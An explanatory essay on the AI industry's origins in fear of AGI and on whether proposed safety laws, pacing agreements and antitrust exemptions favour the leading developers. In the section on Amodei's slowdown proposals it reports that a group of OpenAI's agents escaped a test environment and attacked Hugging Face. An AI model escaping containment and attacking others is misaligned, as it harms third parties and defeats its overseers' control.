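Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jurors answered only questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its donors. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI has a separate appeal there about trade secrets (International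 Business Times, 2026, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

### Why people build what they fear

A fairly short argument can lead someone who fears AGI to sell it. The argument is that AGI is coming whatever any one person does, and that it will go better if careful people are at the frontier. Staying there takes a lot of capital, and the investors who supply it will want products to sell.

By March 2019, OpenAI's founders had accepted all of this except the last step. According to the draft announcement of the new company, it would focus on technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money after building safe AGI. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 the following year.

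Anthropic's founders later went through the same argument. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with at least nine colleagues. The founders left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety, people familiar with the split told Semafor, but they didn't conclude that they should stop building large models.

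Their early money came largely from people who shared their worries. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's head, Sam Bankman-Fried, led the round. He was a prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among its main concerns. So most of Anthropic's first $704 million came from investors who said they feared AGI.

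Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means adopting responsible practices and using competition to make other companies copy them, and stresses that it doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and can choose where to work.

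He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. Tallinn had worried about the same thing when he invested. He was glad to have a company that cared about safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation". By April 2023 he believed his plan had failed. Safety concerns had kept Anthropic from releasing its chatbot much earlier, but he thought the leading companies were now moving too fast for even the conscientious ones to keep AI under control.

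Whether a careful new company makes AGI safer can depend on small changes in its competitors' behavior, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if a careless company builds it first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of getting there first lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time to prepare and adds 3 percentage points to both risks, the total rises to 20.5%, slightly higher than without the newcomer. If the careless companies then copy enough of its practices to cut their own risk by 4 percentage points, the total falls back to 17.5%. Nobody has measured how much the added competition raises the risk or how much imitation lowers it, so people who agree that AGI is dangerous can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

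### AGI as a pitch to investors

Fear of AGI appealed to donors and recruits, while ordinary investors mostly heard about its promise. The fear and the promise are linked, because a machine has to be very powerful to justify either fear or a valuation in the trillions.

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really arrive within ten years. He said those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. That March Altman was considering a deal in which four or five large companies would invest, with returns limited to 50 times their stake if OpenAI built something like a money-making AGI. A year later he told Musk that the first investors in the new company understood "that they should never expect a profit". They could, however, earn up to 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI was offering investors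 a small chance of an enormous return, and without the prospect of AGI, a research group with no products would have had very little to offer them.

Anthropic's early announcements put more weight on safety. In 2021 it promised investors "steerable, interpretable, and robust" systems and expected to focus on research for the time being. By April 2023 its pitch was much more commercial. A fundraising document TechCrunch obtained that month predicted that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In August 2026, before its share sale, Anthropic was expected to tell investors that its potential revenue was more than $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine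 but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

These examples show that the promise of AGI raised money, but not that warnings of extinction did. Fear clearly mattered to Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but their money was tiny by later standards. Anthropic's first two rounds totaled less than 1% of the $81 billion raised in its 2026 share sale. That early money may still have been decisive, because without it Anthropic might have run out of cash before Google and Amazon could invest. But the researchers who had built GPT-3 would probably have found ordinary investors instead.

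### Would the giants have grown anyway?

Several of the largest AI companies were founded for reasons unrelated to fear of AGI. Google started as a search engine and Nvidia as a maker of graphics chips. Facebook built its AI laboratory under Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2016 called Musk's fears "hysterical". Alibaba and Huawei were large before they trained frontier models, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. These companies aren't a clean test of whether the fear mattered, though, because they all reacted to what OpenAI did. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, for example, roughly tripled from $15 billion to $47.5 billion in the financial year after the launch of ChatGPT.

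The best-supported conclusion is that fear changed which companies lead. OpenAI's founders recorded their motives privately at the time, and they set out to challenge Google when it already looked unbeatable. Some of OpenAI's staff then founded Anthropic because they wanted to do the same thing more carefully. Without their worries, most of these researchers would probably have worked on AI anyway, but perhaps at Google or Facebook, which were offering them more money.

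Fear probably also started the race earlier, but the evidence for that is weaker. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. So competition for researchers increased almost at once. Later, Google had a capable chatbot but didn't release it widely until after ChatGPT. Someone would surely have scaled up language models eventually, since chips were improving quickly and Google researchers had published the key design in 2017. No one knows whether OpenAI brought the race forward by months or by years.

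There is little evidence that fear of AGI made the industry more concentrated, and it probably made model development less so. In early 2018 Google submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities submitted 20 to 30 each. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Google two strong competitors in a field it might otherwise have dominated. They did less to reduce the influence of the cloud companies, because they relied on those companies for computing power. In 2016 Musk felt "nauseous" at a draft deal under which OpenAI would promote Microsoft's software in return for cheap computing. Microsoft dropped that condition, but by 2019 OpenAI needed a billion dollars from Microsoft. The cost of chips is enough to explain that dependence, even if fear of AGI played no part.

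Fear of AGI may have added to concentration by giving companies a respectable reason for secrecy. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing both competition and safety. Such secrecy protects a lead whatever the motive, but GPT-4 still lost first place on Chatbot Arena after about a year.

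## Do safety measures shut out competitors?

Whether a safety measure shuts out competitors depends mostly on whom it covers and how long it makes them wait. American AI safety laws largely exempt small developers, so these laws do little to protect the leading companies from competition. Those companies could gain more from mandatory approval before release, an agreement to slow development, early access to the best models, or limits on open-weight models.

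### How a rule can cost a rival more

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. If weaker competitors have to raise their prices or leave the market, the stronger company may earn more from their former customers than it spends on complying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on tests, reports and lawyers. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice the expense, which would be 0.01% of its revenue. A developer with $500 million would spend 1%. A start-up with $5 million would have to spend all its revenue and would probably close.

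If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the giant is at a very slight disadvantage. Companies just above the threshold pay the largest share of their revenue, but 1% is unlikely to ruin them. The exemption would help less if big customers demanded the same tests from exempt companies. A start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing may also use as much computing power as an established developer, in which case a revenue threshold would exempt it but a compute threshold wouldn't.

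Big companies have asked for rules like this before. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against the AI companies, recalls that Chicago's large meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it got their meat back into European markets. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the large packers objected mainly to paying for it. The Treasury kept paying the inspectors, as they wanted, and smaller packers had to meet federal requirements too. The meat really was a danger to health, so this is a good example of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

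### Whom the rules cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, but impose their full duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A smaller company that trains such a model has lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. A start-up that builds an app on top of Claude, or trains a modest model of its own, has none of these duties. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described in June 2026 as relatively strong.

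The European Union has no revenue threshold. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market there must document it and have a copyright policy, though open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation. If training a model takes more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure, its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Mistral is far smaller than OpenAI but has the same duties for any model above that threshold. Of the laws now in force, the European one fits the critics' argument best.

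Proposals in Washington would set higher thresholds. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes the tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the thresholds Anthropic wants.

| Rule | Status | Who has the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations with revenue over $500 million |
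| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | The same |
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations, whatever their revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Developers with revenue over $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |

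The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit everyone. The thresholds support Clark's argument, but they don't protect the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic, since a serious rival would soon pass them by earning $500 million or spending $1 billion.

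The cost of complying matters for those companies, and the $5 million in the example may be far too low. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator. That is about 0.45% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it earned money in the first nine months of 2026. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year. No current proposal requires a smaller company to buy evaluation on that scale, and one would have less to evaluate. But Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, while its rivals would have to set up that testing and auditing from scratch.

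### Disclosure, audits, approval and liability

Disclosure rules are usually the cheapest for developers. They require a developer to publish its safety plan and report accidents, but they don't let anyone delay its product. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would rely on disclosure and people's existing right to sue, and would block several kinds of state AI law for three years.

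Audits cost more because someone has to inspect the company. Anthropic's framework would require each covered developer to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months, according to The Decoder. If few organisations are qualified to do this work, the wait could hurt a young company more than the fee. Amuse on X compares such a shortage to letting only three firms inspect bridges, when every appointment takes nine months to get. The FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog check every year whether there are enough assessors, which might reveal a shortage but wouldn't train more assessors.

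Approval before release is the safety measure most dangerous to a start-up. A start-up with enough cash for 12 months would use up a quarter of it waiting three months for permission to sell its first model, while an established rival kept selling last year's model. Sacks calls Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In remarks from August 2026 quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that the plan would slow American companies badly, let China win and become "pure regulatory capture".

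But delays also harm the leading AI companies, especially if the government reviews only the most advanced models. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days and gave Anthropic's rivals a chance to win its customers. They also hurt smaller companies that used the models, one of which, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, sued.

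Anthropic's draft bill gives the government a narrower power than the "DMV" label suggests. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a different design, in which the commerce secretary could demand proof of "reasonable" precautions and send in government auditors, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. A vague word like "reasonable" can also favour large companies, because they can afford more lawyers to argue about it.

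Sacks and many other critics of regulation would rather rely on liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. In a September column in Townhall, Erick Erickson argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a start-up can't, while liability grows with the damage a product does. Erickson adds that he asked Claude to assemble the case, and that it wrote nearly all of the column, including the conclusion that its maker, Anthropic, was seeking regulatory capture. The point about fixed costs is sound whoever made it. But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, so a start-up with $5 million has little reason to fear a $1 billion claim. Anthropic's assets would also be far too small to cover an accident that killed millions of people.

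The column also complains that Amodei's essay on slowing down never mentions product liability. He has since addressed it in the November sequel. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says regulation should not weaken liability. He also says obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued, which a company that only wanted such protection would have left out.

### Amodei's proposals to slow the frontier

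Amodei asked for binding rules before he asked for a slowdown. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month, Altman was on Capitol Hill promoting OpenAI's own federal plan, which also included mandatory review of models.

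On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He proposed three steps:

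1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips.

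*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains what the second step might involve. Developers could agree that any model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass particular safety checks before they develop it further or release it. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

OpenAI immediately endorsed much of this. It had called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. Altman then agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI representatives later told reporters that the company had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to the Associated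 Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* in the Los Angeles Times.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build a better one. The last principle would require developers to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei still opposed a pause. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its most advanced new models to work on future ones, except for safety research, and it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*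 (2026).

Who would gain from a waiting period depends on which models it covers. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both must wait three months with every new model, the gap stays roughly the same, but if only models that advance the frontier must wait, the follower can catch up. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a law written the same way would hold back the leader most.

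A slowdown that applied to everyone would still help the leader in one way. With more time between model generations, the leader could earn more from each model before paying to train the next, and rivals would have fewer chances to overtake it.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks the rules would help companies that can afford large legal teams. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off. Others, who fear AGI more than Amodei does, think the rules are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Kokotajlo suspects that the talk of pacing is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public pressure for something stronger.

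### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

Sacks answered the September essay with "go ahead." In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". He thought they had good commercial reasons to be careful anyway, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous lawsuits and customers want reliable models.

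Sacks is right that antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. His argument is weaker if rivals are close behind, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world's AI much safer. Amodei says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The market doesn't look like a duopoly, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026 and says that the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

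The word "cartel" also describes a different harm from shutting out competitors. A cartel limits what its own members sell, so customers pay more or wait longer, and companies outside it usually benefit. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone agreed to wait six months, a rival six months behind could catch up. To prevent that, they would need a law that binds outsiders too, and Amodei has asked for one. In a passage The American Conservative quotes, he writes that regulation of all US frontier companies is the most effective method because it reaches those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A company trying to hold back its rivals would want this law, and so would one that sincerely feared a reckless competitor, so we can infer very little about his motives from the request.

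The antitrust problem is real in either case. The Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements outright, including "naked" agreements among competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could fall into this group, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each chose its own timetable.

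Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would change this. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would let competitors share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. The risks include theft by China and other named countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can't oversee or shut down. Before beginning an agreed delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice stating the risk and the scope of the delay. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for practically no other purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk.

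These are fairly strict conditions, but the text has gaps. The companies have to notify the Justice Department but don't need its permission. The bill keeps the notice secret, so a smaller company might never learn of an agreement that affected it. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts from protection, but only in the part about exchanging information, not in the part about agreed delays. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists all three practices as still illegal without mentioning that difference. A court would probably agree with the summary, since fixing prices isn't a safety purpose, but it would be easy to make this explicit in the bill.

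The argument for an exemption is that the first company to act cautiously puts itself at a disadvantage. A June executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* suggests that several companies might be willing to offer more time if their rivals did the same, but would be afraid to discuss it. It also quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its answers. The article discloses that its authors advised on the bill and support it.

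Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust waiver a ruse. Some smaller technology companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would be quicker than a new law and easier to withdraw, but it wouldn't stop a private company from suing.

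### Early access to restricted models

A developer can also favour some companies by choosing who gets a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was good at finding software flaws. It gave the model to partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026).

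Project Glasswing's partners can repair their own software before attackers get tools of similar strength. This protects the millions of people who use that software, which is the main reason for choosing large companies. But a cloud or security company with early access can also improve the products it sells, while a competing start-up has to use a weaker model. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an April analysis in ProMarket arguing that the project could break the Sherman Act because its members share technical information and have exclusive use of the model.

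The value of this head start is uncertain, but it probably doesn't last long. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in mid-2026 open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A few months can still matter a great deal in computer security, where the product that finds a flaw first may win the customer. But Anthropic gives up sales while it restricts a model, and the companies that got early access included its competitors Google and Microsoft, so the scheme would be a poor way to hold back its strongest rivals.

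### Open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models could protect the leading AI companies more than paperwork requirements do, because free models a few months behind the frontier hold down what those companies can charge. The safety case for limits is also fairly strong. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove those safeguards, and Just Security notes that they can cheaply train away a model's refusals. The developer also can't recall the copies if it discovers a danger later.

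A law can exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way of shutting their systems down. OpenAI could do that by cutting off access, but Meta couldn't shut down an open-weight model running on thousands of other people's machines. Unless the final text made an exception, this reasonable-sounding rule might end open releases of the most capable models.

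Both sides can cite the shrinking gap between open and closed models. The AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 10 months in 2025. If an open model can soon do what made Mythos Preview worth restricting, the public has less time to prepare and Anthropic has less time to charge a premium. Limits on open weights would help with both problems, so the companies' support for such limits wouldn't show which one worries them more. US limits might solve neither problem if Chinese developers kept publishing their models.

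In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, instead proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks every rule Amodei has asked for would end in regulatory capture because only the frontier developers understand the technology well enough to help write the rules. Under Gold's proposal, Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day the model went on sale.

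This would slow the development of frontier models by making it unprofitable. The hypothetical developer from earlier spends $1 billion on training and $20 a year per user on running its model. If anyone can download the model, competitors can offer it for little more than $20 a year per user, and the developer can't earn back the $1 billion. Investors would probably fund much less training.

Gold presents the proposal as a slowdown that would require a sacrifice from Amodei, but it is a poor test of his sincerity. Someone would refuse to publish a model's weights whether they believed the model could help terrorists or only wanted to keep selling it. The proposal also exempts models that a company keeps to itself, so a developer could use its best private model to build the next one, which is the practice Amodei says he most wants to slow down.

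## What have AI companies lobbied for?

Most of the leading AI companies have lobbied against strict safety laws, which they should have supported if they wanted a barrier against smaller rivals. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have mostly resisted state AI laws or asked Congress to override them. OpenAI worked against several strict proposals before it endorsed a fairly demanding state law in 2026. Only Anthropic has regularly backed new safety laws, and it has also bargained to soften some of them.

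### What policy experts say about industry influence

Much lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, in January and February 2024. The paper's definition of regulatory capture includes weak rules that result from industry influence and harm the public. By this definition, a company that talks Congress out of passing a useful law has captured policy just as much as one that obtains a licensing scheme to keep out rivals.

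Most of the experts worried about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers weren't yet seeking legal barriers because they weren't yet making money from their products. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Anthropic's revenue has since made the first reason outdated, but the second is still somewhat persuasive.

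The experts most often named these channels of influence, with the number of interviews for each:

- **Agenda-setting (15):** steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others.
- **Advocacy (13):** private meetings, dinners, briefings and ordinary lobbying.
- **Academic capture (10):** funding researchers, or lending them computing power, in ways that shape what they study.
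- **Information management (9):** withholding awkward facts and publicising flattering ones.
- **Status (7):** officials' deference to famous executives and to people who build the technology.
- **Media capture (7):** sponsored articles, events held jointly with news outlets, and friendly relations with journalists.

Companies can use agenda-setting to discourage regulation or to shape it. They tell officials that regulation would let China win, or draw them into technical arguments that outsiders are bound to lose. They also publish their own safety policies, which legislators can copy. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, so that they would spend little more while competitors had to catch up. Karpf accuses Anthropic of this form of regulatory capture.

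The numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through people they knew and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. A count of 15 means only that a channel came up as important in 15 interviews, not that it changed any official's decision. Most of the experts didn't think that industry had already captured US policy. Some of the counts are also out of date. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, all of them before AI money poured into the 2026 elections.

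### Positions on actual bills

Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's Altman asked US senators for a licensing agency while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had earlier urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on businesses that put a model to a risky use.

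Mistral wanted lighter rules too. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Mistral and the large American companies asked for broadly similar things, although the capture theory predicts that they would be on opposite sides.

The table leaves out general calls for regulation and covers only particular laws and proposals. A dash means that the position isn't clear.

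| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Sought lighter duties | – | Sought lighter duties | LeCun signed a protest letter | – |
| SB 1047 (California), 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California), 2025 | Asked for an easier way to comply | Endorsed | – | Welcomed it after it became law | Criticised |
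| Federal preemption of state laws | For | Only with a national standard | For | For | For |
| SB 315 (Illinois), 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California), 2026 | – | Supported | – | – | – |

SB 1047 is the best test of the charge because it was the strictest American bill in the table. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules instead. Anthropic first asked Wiener to remove penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After he made some of the changes it wanted, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom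 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

The following year Newsom signed SB 53. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) describes it as a more limited version of the vetoed bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal safety rules as already complying with California's.

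Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring independent audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, while three technology trade groups opposed it. One of them, Chamber of Progress, lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. A trade group's letter is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter, since members may disagree, but a member that objected could have said so publicly, as companies sometimes do.

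The two endorsements came with conditions. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy site, reports that amendments negotiated with Anthropic and others delayed the law's start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the law created no civil liability. The blog anintent repeats a report that OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Neither source is strong, but if they are right, OpenAI will accept audits, whose cost it can predict, while trying to avoid lawsuits that could ruin it.

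AI companies can also call publicly for oversight without saying who should do it. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already tests some frontier models. He told the Associated Press, in its report for the Los Angeles Times, that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that office and preferred to set their own terms for audits and choose particular evaluators.

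Anthropic also supported California's two 2026 auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The laws set up standards for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. They probably put little direct burden on Anthropic's rivals, but they could help Anthropic by giving official standing to the kind of outside evaluation it already pays for.

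Trade groups have fought rules on everyday products just as hard. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies spent millions on lobbying in the state that year and hinted that they might move elsewhere, and the trade group TechNet ran advertisements urging a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Newsom vetoed the bill, but in 2026 he signed another that requires chatbot operators to assess risks before release.

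### One national rule in place of many

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Nearly all the leading companies want some form of it for AI, but they disagree about whether Congress must first create a replacement for the state laws.

The most sweeping proposal, in 2025, would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years without creating a national safety standard. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass it. Amodei publicly argued that the freeze was too blunt, although he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws once it existed. The Senate rejected the freeze 99–1. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that supporters then tried and failed to attach federal preemption of state AI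 laws to a defence bill.

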